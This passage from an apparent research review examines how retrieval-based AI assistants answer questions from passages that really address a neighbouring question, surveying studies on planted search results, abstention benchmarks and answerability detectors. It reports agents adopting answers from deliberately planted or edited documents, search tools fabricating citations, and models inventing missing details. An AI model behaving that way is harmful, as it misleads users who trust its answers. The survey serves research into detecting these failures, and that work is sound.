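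A test with an answer key marks all three as wrong. To identify a substitution, researchers also have to know that the passages lacked the answer and which nearby question the wrong answer fits. Even then, an answer of just "30 days" could be a true statement about online orders or a false one about the shop. Both mislead the customer, and short-answer tests count them together.

### Planting the answer to a neighbouring question

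In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which they knew the neighbouring question in advance. They took benchmark questions with known answers and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one so that the answer changed. For example, one question asked how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and the rewrite asked about 2023 (108). Another rewrite asked for the brother of the person in the original question. The team kept a rewrite only if GPT-5.4 judged that it was unambiguous, that the new answer was correct for it and that the old answer was not.

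For each question, the team then created ten search results that truthfully answered the rewritten question, each leading to an artificial web page. Whenever the AI agent searched, a program mixed these with the real results, ranked them all by similarity to the query and returned the top ten. The agent still had to answer the original question. The pages never went on the public web, where they could have spoiled later tests.

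Let q be the original question, b the answer to the rewritten one, C the ordinary documents and D the added ones. The adoption rate is the probability that the agent M gives the neighbouring answer when it can search both:

adoption rate = Pr[M(q; C ∪ D) = b]

The team tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, running each question three times with the added documents and three times without them. Tongyi DeepResearch is an open model built for this kind of search. HLE contains expert-level academic questions, and the other three benchmarks mostly require multi-step searches.

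| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without added documents | Accuracy with them | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | xbench | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| | GAIA | 66.0% | 57.3% | 17.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 27.0% | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| | HLE | 28.7% | 26.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | xbench | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| | GAIA | 59.0% | 53.3% | 22.0% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 31.7% | 22.0% | 29.0% |
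| | HLE | 30.7% | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | xbench | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |
| | GAIA | 62.3% | 57.0% | 10.7% |
| | BrowseComp+ | 43.0% | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| | HLE | 46.7% | 44.7% | 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 17.3. It fell in eleven of the twelve pairings, and six of those falls are too large to attribute to chance. It rose only for Gemini on BrowseComp+, and that gain is also too large to attribute to chance. The adoption rate averaged 18.7%, about three times the fall in accuracy, partly because agents often adopted the neighbouring answer to questions they would have got wrong anyway. On xbench, Tongyi adopted it in 20.7% of the cases it had answered correctly without the added documents, and in 41.3% of those it had answered wrongly. Nine of the twelve pairings show the same tendency.

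The added documents may not have caused all of these matches. An agent that confuses 2023 with 2024 could answer 108 without them, and Zhang and colleagues report the adoption rate only for runs that included them. But chance confusion would not explain why accuracy fell so far on xbench.

Tongyi and Gemini were about equally accurate on xbench before the team added the planted results, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how easily an agent substitutes a neighbouring answer. The planted results appeared in all 100 sampled runs for each agent. Tongyi opened at least one planted page in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2, although the extracts in the results already contained the neighbouring answer. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues read closely, Gemini was also better at keeping track of conditions such as the year.

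### When agents adopt the neighbouring answer

Evidence seems to have more influence when it appears late in a search. Tongyi adopted a planted document's answer 9% of the time when the document appeared early, 10% when it appeared in the middle, and 15% when it appeared near the end. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the difference between early and late is only six answers.

Format had a modest effect too. On GAIA, the adoption rate was 23% when documents gave the neighbouring answer in a labelled field and 19% when they stated it in ordinary prose. The prose documents changed Tongyi's answers without changing its overall accuracy. It got 60 of the 100 questions right both with and without them, but with them it gave the neighbouring answer to 19, including 8 it had previously got right. Other questions must have gone from wrong to right, by chance or because the documents helped.

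Documents about a neighbouring question can help. One question asked for the protagonist of a video game that a certain company had adapted for a console with very little memory. Without the added documents, Gemini identified the wrong game and answered "Bounty Bob". A planted document gave the game's title, *Venture*, which was the answer to the rewritten question. From the title, Gemini correctly identified the protagonist as Winky. Clues like this may explain why its accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose by 9.3 points.

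The same kind of clue misled Tongyi. The task was to find a chemical's catalogue number, but the planted documents gave a molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi correctly identified the figure as a weight, then searched for a compound with that weight and returned its catalogue number, which was wrong. The adoption rate excludes this case because the final answer was not 325.8, even though the planted documents caused the error.

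Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to identify what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The model could use evidence about a related question to guide further searches, but could base its final answer on that evidence only if it also fitted the original question. Adoption on xbench fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 12 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small.

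Accuracy with the planted documents rose by even less, from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the avoided substitutions seem to have become other wrong answers. Mohammadi found that a one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims when the material did not cover part of a question. The tests used different models, but a ready-made answer to a neighbouring question may be harder to guard against than missing information.

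### What planted documents can't show

The main unknown is how often an ordinary search returns passages this close to the question. Zhang and colleagues wrote their passages to match the question, repeated the answer in several places on each page and supplied ten per question. The average of 18.7% therefore applies when such passages are plentiful, and is weak evidence of how often users receive a substituted answer. Real collections can contain many near matches, as Tian and colleagues found with tables that differed only in their rows, but a collection of unrelated articles may contain few.

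The planted results also shared ten places with the real ones, so they may have pushed out pages that contained the right answer, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy. The adoption rate is less affected because it counts only answers that match the planted one.

Some of the planted documents may also have been false. Human annotators checked 40 of the rewrites and found the new answer wrong for the original question in every case, but they could confirm it as correct for the rewritten question in only 34. An agent that adopted one of the other six answers was still answering the wrong question, but its answer may have been false even for the rewritten one.

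Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* test used passages from an ordinary search of the game's wiki rather than planted ones. Each question began with a short story about a player, such as someone riding a horse across the plains. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that matched the story but lacked the fact needed to answer. The team tested ten models both with and without the stories, and all ten abstained more often without them. A search might return adjacent passages in the same way when a customer explains their whole situation before asking about a faulty laptop.

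When models could request up to two more rounds of search, the average share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a recent addition to Minecraft, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

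That is a substitution, but the failures as a whole can't be counted as substitutions. Thakur and colleagues sorted replies into admissions of ignorance, denials that the item exists and attempts to answer. The attempts include invented answers, such as the 8 points that Llama 3.3 70B gave for copper horse armour when it had no retrieved passages. Even the Qwen3 reply that gave the figure for golden horse armour named that item, so it was not a silent substitution.

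### Questions with missing context

General tests of abstention cover more questions but give less detail about the errors. *AbstentionBench*, built by a team at Meta, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and the team tested 20 models on it. The category closest to answering from an adjacent passage is "underspecified context", where the accompanying text lacks a detail the question requires. The team created some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

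The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. On average, abstention was 24% lower in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. Giving one of them more time to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning models often made up the missing details of a problem and then solved it. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

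*AbstentionBench* doesn't measure how many of the failures were substitutions. Its grader, a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, only labeled whether each reply was an abstention. A reply that used a nearby fact from the text and one that made up a number both count as non-abstentions.

The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but newer ones still often answer when the right answer is missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), models matched reading-comprehension questions to a shared pool from which researchers had removed two in every five answers. The models answered between 17% and 100% of the questions whose answers were gone. Two Gemini models that differed by 0.3 points in accuracy differed by 42 points on this measure. Adding a "none" option lowered the range to 10% to 56%, but ten of the eleven models then chose it more often when the right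 answer was present.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. The models differed much more in their overall willingness to answer than in how they responded to the missing answer. Itai and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude's refusals. Choosing a plausible wrong option is similar to substitution, but that option may not be the answer to any neighbouring question.

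Agents that take actions have a related problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 15 models tasks in which a reason to stop emerged partway through. The models stopped correctly in 48.5% to 79.4% of runs. For every model, most failures came after it had seen the reason to stop.

### AI search tools in 2025

Public AI search tools have also answered when they should have declined. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and asked eight tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address from an excerpt, for a total of 1,600 queries. A traditional Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

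The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered, even though none of the publishers blocked its access. All the other tools gave wrong answers more often than they said they couldn't find the article. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

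Some of these errors resemble substitution. Perplexity Pro cited copies of the article on other sites for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, although the Tow Center had asked for the original publisher and the Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity. Other errors look like invention. Grok 3's citations led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts, and the Tow Center found that many such addresses were fabricated. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The test graded only whether the source was correct, so it's unclear how many of the wrong articles were on the same subject.

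Columbia Journalism Review notes that people may not typically use these tools to identify excerpts, and that the researchers ran each query only once. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so the percentages describe early 2025. The test is still good evidence that a search tool can reach millions of people while almost never reporting that its search has failed.

### Products with the answer missing

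Adjacent passages arise easily. Do Rosario and colleagues collected each document in their study specifically to answer its question, but for 18 questions (1.8%) the document still lacked the fact. A company's files were not chosen with its customers' questions in mind, so they will probably leave more questions unanswered.

Over three rounds of the same 18 questions, Google's product answered 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times. CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the study, but they hid the products' names from the AI judges and published their records, and their product came last of the three on the study's main score.

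Most of these answers were not substitutions. A correct answer can't have come from documents that don't contain it, so the 33 correct answers from Google's product must have come from the model's memory or a lucky guess. The same is true of the correct answers from OpenAI's product (6 of 12) and CustomGPT.ai's (6 of 9). Some of the three products' 29 wrong answers may have come from an adjacent passage, but the study didn't trace them. The 98.1% rate for Google's product therefore measures how often it answered without support from the documents, and its substitution rate must be much lower.

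Do Rosario and colleagues also counted wrong answers to the other 982 questions over the three rounds. Google's product gave 70 and CustomGPT.ai's gave 64, almost all with retrieved sources. They conclude that this usually happens because the search finds material that doesn't settle the question and the product answers anyway. That is plausible, but they recorded only whether the product had retrieved something, not whether the retrieved text contained the answer. In a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures in earlier pilot runs, the text did contain the answer, so those were ordinary errors or unnecessary refusals.

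### A maternal-health assistant

In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without retrieved passages. They work at HelpMum Africa and evaluated their own Android assistant, which answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care offline. It runs a small Gemma model and searches 21,673 clinically reviewed passages by keyword. It also checks each passage against the question's topic, the stage of pregnancy or infancy, and the action requested.

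The search accepted at least one passage for 74 of 150 test questions. The model answered each of the 74 with the passages and again without them, and a language model compared the two replies. The passages improved 11 answers and made no important difference to 52. They made four worse, and another seven were worse in some respect for reasons that the team could not clearly trace to the passages. These are the four:

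| What the question was about | What the passage was about | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which maternal and newborn records to keep | Diet during pregnancy and breastfeeding | Gave dietary advice and not advice on records |
| Headache with changes in vision | Weight gain | Added unrequested details about weight and body-mass index |
| Rapid weight gain, swelling and headache | Itching at night | Kept the urgent advice to contact a clinic but added advice about itching |
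| Why infants need routine vaccines | Breastfeeding and vaccination | Explained the main benefit but added advice on breastfeeding and medicines |

Only the answer about records is a full substitution. The other three addressed the question but included irrelevant material. The rate of full substitution is therefore one in 74, or 1.4%. Counting all four as answers distorted by a passage gives 5.4%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 13.1%. The rate of full substitution is far below the adoption rates in *Lazy Grounding*, perhaps because nobody had written these passages to match a near-identical question.

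The diet advice came from a clinically reviewed passage, so checking the facts in the collection would not have prevented the error. The keyword search probably matched the passage because it and the question shared general words about mothers and babies. Okenla and colleagues suggest comparing the action requested with what the passage offers, and telling the model to use only the evidence the question needs. They haven't yet tested whether this works.

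By reading the passages, the team also found other kinds of error. In an answer about dating a pregnancy, the model added a claim about the hormone hCG that was not in the passage. In other cases, the model ignored an unsuitable passage. For example, the system retrieved a passage on diabetes for a question about convulsions, but the answer didn't mention diabetes.

The team used fixed questions without patients, so the results don't show how often real users would receive an answer like the one about records, or whether a new mother who received one would ask again.

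## Whether systems can tell that a passage does not answer

Answerability detection means judging whether the passages contain an answer. The maternal-health assistant failed to do this when it used a passage about diet to answer a question about which records to keep. Developers can detect a missing answer in several ways, and some work much better than others when given a passage on a related topic.

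### What SQuAD 2.0 showed

In early reading-comprehension tests, every paragraph was guaranteed to contain the answer, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was the answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a paragraph could not answer, and combined them with answerable ones to make SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to be on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for.

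One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The question is, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

The best model scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstained. The same model had scored 85.8 on the older version of the test, in which every question had an answer. When models or people answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the crowdworker had in mind.

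Models have since overtaken the human score, but *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on other kinds of text, and that naturally occurring unanswerable questions were still hard. The crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph, often by negating a statement or using an opposite, and a model may learn to spot these habits.

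*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, which real users had asked before anyone had found a passage. Some had answers elsewhere on the web that the search had missed, and others needed several facts from different places. Some were too vague to answer or assumed something false.

### A cut-off on search similarity

The detector that needs the least computation uses the similarity scores the search has already produced. If the best passage scores below a fixed cut-off, the assistant declines to answer, as Shanivendra's tax system does. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested how well the top score separates searches that found something relevant from those that didn't, using 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. They measured this on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

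The top score reached about 0.75 for two of the retrievers on ordinary topical searches, but was between 0.52 and 0.61 for every retriever on questions that required logical reasoning. It fell as low as 0.536 on questions that depended on time, where a document from the wrong year can still match the topic.

The gap between the best score and a lower-ranked one is more informative:

gap = s₁ − sₖ

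Here s₁ is the top score and sₖ is the score of the k-th passage. Suppose the top passage scores 0.85 in two searches. If the 25th scores 0.84 in one and 0.60 in the other, the second search is more likely to have found a passage that stands out because it is relevant. For the retriever that scored 0.536 on time questions, switching to the gap raised the result to 0.661. Holdcroft and colleagues also had a model answer only the 10% of reasoning questions with the most promising searches. It got 74.1% right when they chose the questions by the gap and 65.8% when they chose by the top score, compared with 63.5% when it answered every question.

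This improvement may not help with the faulty laptop. If the retailer's only page on returns is the policy for online orders, that page will score far above the pages on delivery and gift cards, and the gap will make the assistant confident in the wrong policy.

A stricter cut-off also discards useful passages. *GuidedRAG* (2026) used 540 questions about things its documents did not cover, and a comparison set of answerable questions. A cut-off of 0.83 kept most of the passages retrieved for the answerable questions, but also 19% to 28% of those retrieved for the unanswerable ones.

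### Asking the model whether the passage is enough

A language model can compare a question with a passage more closely than a similarity score can. The labelling model used by Joren and colleagues produced labels that matched the experts' in 93% of cases, but it was large and had a detailed prompt. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) asked a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether "the passage contain[s] enough information to answer the question".

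Half of the questions in each of the four test sets were unanswerable, so guessing would score 50%. The small model was right on 85.6% of SQuAD 2.0 and 87.0% of RepLiQA, a set built on documents that models have not seen in training. On two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it scored 58.9% and 53.5%. The model could usually tell whether a single fact was present, but it could barely tell whether all the facts needed for an answer were there.

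*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats a failure to abstain as an answer to a misread question. This describes silent substitution well, because "30 days" answers "How long do I have to return an online order?" rather than the customer's question. A system could therefore work out which question its draft answers and compare that with the one the customer asked. The description fits invention less well, since a made-up "45 days" does address the customer's question.

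### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues used this variation to reduce errors when models answered from memory. Retrieval weakens the method because every attempt may rely on the same unsuitable passage and so give the same wrong answer.

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, gives the example of a question about which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. The model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five. In symbols, the chance of an answer r to a question q is:

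Pr(r | q) = Σ Pr(r | q, C) × Pr(C | q)

The sum covers every set of passages C that the search might return. If the search returns the same set every time, only one term is left. Asking again then measures how consistently the model reads those passages, not whether they were the right ones.

Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from six datasets five times each. With an ordinary passage search, all five answers agreed in 59% of the errors. With a system that also searched a graph of linked facts, they agreed in 42%. More attempts helped little. With 20 answers per question, 68% of the ordinary system's errors on one dataset were still unanimous.

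Some of these errors were probably wrong answers the model would have given consistently without retrieval, so the figures are an upper limit on the errors caused by repeated retrieval. Of the graph system's 141 unanimous errors, 89 had a record of the search route, and in all 89 the search had found something, so empty searches don't explain these errors.

Combining checks made the accepted answers more reliable. Julka accepted an answer only if the five attempts agreed, the passages supported it and the graph connected it to the question. Of the answers that passed, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But only 7.7% passed, so a customer would get a refusal about 92% of the time.

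### Reading the model's internal states

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use to choose the next word. These numbers may contain signs that the passage doesn't contain the answer, even when the model answers anyway.

Luo and colleagues looked for such signs with very simple arithmetic. They took labelled examples and recorded the state at the end of each prompt, at one middle layer. They averaged the states for contexts that contained the answer, and subtracted the average for contexts that did not:

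d = mean(h | answer present) − mean(h | answer absent)

The result, d, is a direction that points from "absent" towards "present". To judge a new passage, the system multiplies its state h by d, number by number, and adds up the results:

s = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ

The system abstains if s is below a threshold. Suppose each state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) when the answer is present and (2, 2) when it is absent. Then d is (2, −1), and the two averages score 7 and 2. If the threshold is halfway between those scores, at 4.5, the system answers when a new state is (3, 1), which scores 5, and abstains when it is (2, 3), which scores 1.

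The method's main advantage is that it stays nearly as accurate on new data. When Luo and colleagues calculated the direction on one dataset and used it on another, average accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, from 82.5% to 80.2%. Two classifiers trained to make the same judgement lost 16 and 22 points. The table compares the direction with simply asking the model and with the more accurate of the two classifiers. The last two columns are averages over the three other datasets.

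| Test set | Asking the model | Direction from another dataset | Classifier from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 73.3% |
| RepLiQA | 87.0% | 90.4% | 73.9% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9% | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5% | 69.3% | 57.5% |

The direction did no better on SQuAD 2.0 than asking the model whether the passage answered the question, but it did much better on MuSiQue. The model's states therefore contained information about the missing facts that its reply did not reflect. The trained classifiers seem to have learned features of their training data that don't apply to other data.

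*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), which introduced the method, adds evidence that the signal affects behaviour, because pushing a model's state along the direction made the model abstain. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 more elaborate signals based on disagreement between different parts of a model. None reliably separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but a simple difference of averages did.

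The threshold is harder to set in practice than in these tests. Luo and colleagues used the median score on each new dataset, which works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. In Do Rosario and colleagues' study of commercial products, only 18 of 1,000 questions lacked an answer in the documents. A system using the median threshold would decline 500 of the 1,000 questions, at least 482 of them wrongly. A developer would need a good estimate of how often the documents lack an answer.

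The developer also needs access to the model's internal states, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. The largest models in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading models.

### When the passage offers something usable

These detectors look for signs that an answer is missing, but an edited document can contain a clear, false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan built a test called GRAB-RAG that gives a model the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets support the right answer. Others contain only passages that ranked highly in the search but lack the answer. In the misleading sets, one passage has been edited to replace the right answer with a wrong one. For example, when the question is who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edited passage names Anne Archer instead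 of Tami Lynn.

Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were prompted to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the time. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the time on average, and one model reached 74.3% on one dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

The table shows how often the models answered under five approaches. The last two approaches compare the passages with an answer the model gave from memory.

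| Approach | With supporting passages | With a misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Abstain if the answer from memory differs | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

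Having models first reason about whether the passages were sufficient helped only a little more than the plain instruction. Models caught more errors when they compared the answer with their memory, but they then declined many questions that the passages answered correctly.

The result for missing answers is more relevant to the laptop question. Those passages were on the right topic but didn't answer the question, and even small models nearly always declined when told to. The misleading passage does answer the question, and a careful person who had only that page would also say "Anne Archer". GRAB-RAG therefore shows that a check for sufficiency can't detect false information, which is a weaker criticism than saying that models can't tell when a passage doesn't answer the question.

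The collapse may mean that models decline mainly when they have nothing to answer with. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this more directly by adding an unsupported premise to the question in each of a set of school maths problems. One problem never mentions prices. When its question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that the problem contains no financial information. When the question begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplies 14 by $3 and answers $42.

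The table shows how often four models pointed out that the problem couldn't be answered from the information given. These figures are for premises about a person named in the problem.

| Model | Premise that can't be used | Premise that can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% |

Every model was less likely to object when it had a usable number. But the number was a price supplied by the user, which is reasonable to accept. Madiraju acknowledges this, and did not tell the models to rely only on the original problem. The finding applies to retrieval by analogy. An assistant may be more likely to notice that its only passage doesn't answer the question if the passage gives the opening hours of the returns desk than if it gives a usable number such as "30 days".

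In a similar test on SQuAD passages, models sometimes claimed that the passage itself contained the invented premise, which is harder to defend as cooperation with the user. An assistant that did this would give the customer a false source as well as an unsupported answer.

Madiraju then told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its rate of correctly rejecting questions with contradictory information fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one small model. But the constraint-checking instruction that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini reduced substitutions a little, so the wording or the model may matter.

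Using a separate model as a judge may not solve the problem either. When Madiraju removed a necessary step from worked solutions and asked models whether the answer followed, the models approved 78% to 99% of the solutions. Some of those approvals are defensible, because a reader could often work out the missing step. The largest judge flagged invented facts 29.3% of the time but missing steps only 4.7% of the time. The models showed the reverse pattern when answering, so how a model judges is a poor guide to how it behaves as an assistant.

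### Changing the names

A model may also answer from memory because it recognises a name. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. If an answer comes from the passages, changing the names in them should change the answer to match.

The system first finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages. It replaces each one with an invented substitute of the same type, using the same substitute throughout. The model answers the new version, and the system translates any substitutes in the answer back to the originals. It does this for three versions, or "worlds", and calculates:

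score = worlds in which the translated answer matches the original ÷ 3

The system answers if the score is at least 0.6, so at least two of the three worlds must match. If someone asks who runs Procter & Gamble and the passages describe only its products, the model might give a name from its training data. When the company has an invented name, the training data contains no such answer, and the model's answers no longer match.

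Nguyen and colleagues compared passages that supported an answer with passages that mentioned the right names but did not support it. GPT-5.1's answers matched in 80.4% of worlds with supporting passages and 21.5% of worlds with unsupporting ones. When the substitute names were real instead of invented, the second figure rose to 47.5%, probably because the model had also learned about those names in training.

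Twin Worlds also avoided many unnecessary refusals. On a set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 declined 70.1% of the time with Twin Worlds and 70.7% with a check based on Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context. On a set of ordinary trivia questions, it declined 0.5% of the time with Twin Worlds and 49.6% with the sufficiency check.

In a harder test, Twin Worlds declined 71% of 200 unanswerable questions, while the sufficiency check declined 11% and a check for agreement among answers declined 9%. The comparison is biased against the other two methods, because Nguyen and colleagues chose questions on which both favoured answering, but it does show that Twin Worlds can catch errors they miss. One question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage states that Bale spent much of his career as a winger, but doesn't mention the final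 season. The model answered "winger" every time when the passage used Bale's real name. With invented names, it found no information in two of the three worlds, so the system declined.

Twin Worlds would probably not catch the error in the laptop case. Changing the retailer's name leaves "online", "shop" and "30 days" unchanged. A model that overlooks the difference between online and shop purchases could answer "30 days" in all three worlds and get a perfect score. The method tests whether an answer depends on the passages, and an answer taken from the wrong policy still depends on them.

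### Which mismatches systems detect

Models can be much better at detecting some kinds of mismatch between question and passage than others, and an overall score does not show the difference. *RefusalBench* (2025) reports each kind separately. When the necessary information was missing, models were right 76% to 98% of the time on one of its two sets. When the passage was more general or more specific than the question, as national figures would be for a question about one city, the best result on either set was 31.1%, from Claude Sonnet 4.

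Small mismatches were also harder to detect than large ones. When the passages were only slightly altered, o4-mini declined to answer 17.8% of the time and GPT-4o 62.8%. With the strongest alterations, o4-mini declined about as often as GPT-4o.

Evidence for other kinds of mismatch is less direct:

| Mismatch | Example | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A neighbouring temple | Repeated answers can all be wrong. Twin Worlds detects many answers recalled from a familiar name. |
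| Date | The wrong quarter or season | Similarity cut-offs are close to chance for some retrievers. |
| Place | Another country's rules | No separate detection rate. |
| Quantity | A price or time limit that the source doesn't support | Models object less when they can use the number. Twin Worlds leaves numbers unchanged. |
| Scope | A general rule for a specific case | The best model in *RefusalBench* was right 31.1% of the time. |

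SQuAD 2.0 contains several of these, but its usual score combines them. In a sample of 100 of its unanswerable questions, 21 involved a changed entity, number or date. One asks for the sea-level projection in the fourth assessment report, but the paragraph gives the figure from the third. Rajpurkar and colleagues put all 21 in one category, so even a breakdown by their categories wouldn't show whether a model does worse on dates than on names. GRAB-RAG also changes names, years and numbers, but it changes the answer and leaves the conditions in the question alone, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell that a passage is about the wrong year.

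Tests with tables show more clearly how models handle differing conditions. The retrievers that Tian and colleagues tested could often detect when a table lacked a necessary column, but not when only the rows differed. The model that read the tables scored only about two-thirds as well when the right table was one of five similar ones as when it was given that table alone.

Place mismatches are hard to study partly because people overlook them. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators re-examined yes-or-no questions from two established datasets and judged 9% of the questions in one and 13% in the other unanswerable, although the datasets listed a "yes" or "no" for each. One question asked whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage about the games never mentioned Australia. Training or grading a model on such labels would reward it for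 treating a related passage as sufficient.

The laptop question involves another mismatch, between buying in a shop and buying online. SQuAD 2.0 has related categories for impossible conditions and for terms that exclude each other, which made up 19 of the 100 sampled questions. None of these tests measures how often systems detect the mismatch when a policy fits the customer's question except for one condition. A developer could measure this by taking a policy that answers the question and changing one condition at a time, such as the place of purchase, the date or the type of product.

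## Whether a true answer to another question misleads the reader

Systems often miss a mismatch as small as "online" for "shop". The customer might catch it and lose little more than the time it takes to ask again. But research on conversation and experiments with political debates suggest that many people don't notice when an answer addresses a different question, and that someone who does notice can still come away with a false belief.

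### Why people expect a reply to be relevant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret each other by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, sum up the theory as four expectations, that a speaker will give the right amount of information, tell the truth, speak in an appropriate manner and be relevant. Listeners use these expectations to infer more than the words state. If a visitor asks where to buy aspirin and a local replies, "There's a chemist on Mill Street," the visitor will assume that the chemist is open, because directions to a closed shop would be no help. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

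The same process can turn a true reply into a false belief. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the faulty laptop with "You can return an online order within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." The customer might reason like this, probably without putting it into words:

1. I asked about a laptop from the shop, and this is the reply.
2. The reply must bear on my question, or the assistant would have written something else.
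3. A time limit for online orders bears on my question only if the shop has the same limit.
4. So I have 30 days.

Nothing in the reply is false, and the customer may have read every word of it, including "online". The error occurs at step 2, where the customer assumes the assistant had a good reason to mention online orders.

With a human speaker, that assumption is usually sound. Let p be the customer's first estimate of the chance that the shop has the same limit. Let a be the chance that the speaker would mention the online rule if the limits were the same, and b the chance if they were different. After hearing the online rule, the customer should believe that the limits match with probability:

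Pr(same limit | reply) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

An employee who knew that the shop had a different limit would rarely answer with the online one. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the employee's reply raises the probability that the shop has the same limit from 50% to 90%. But an assistant that repeats whatever its search returned would mention the online limit in either case, so a and b are equal and the probability stays at 50%. A customer who reads the assistant's reply as they would read an employee's will be too confident that the online limit applies in the shop.

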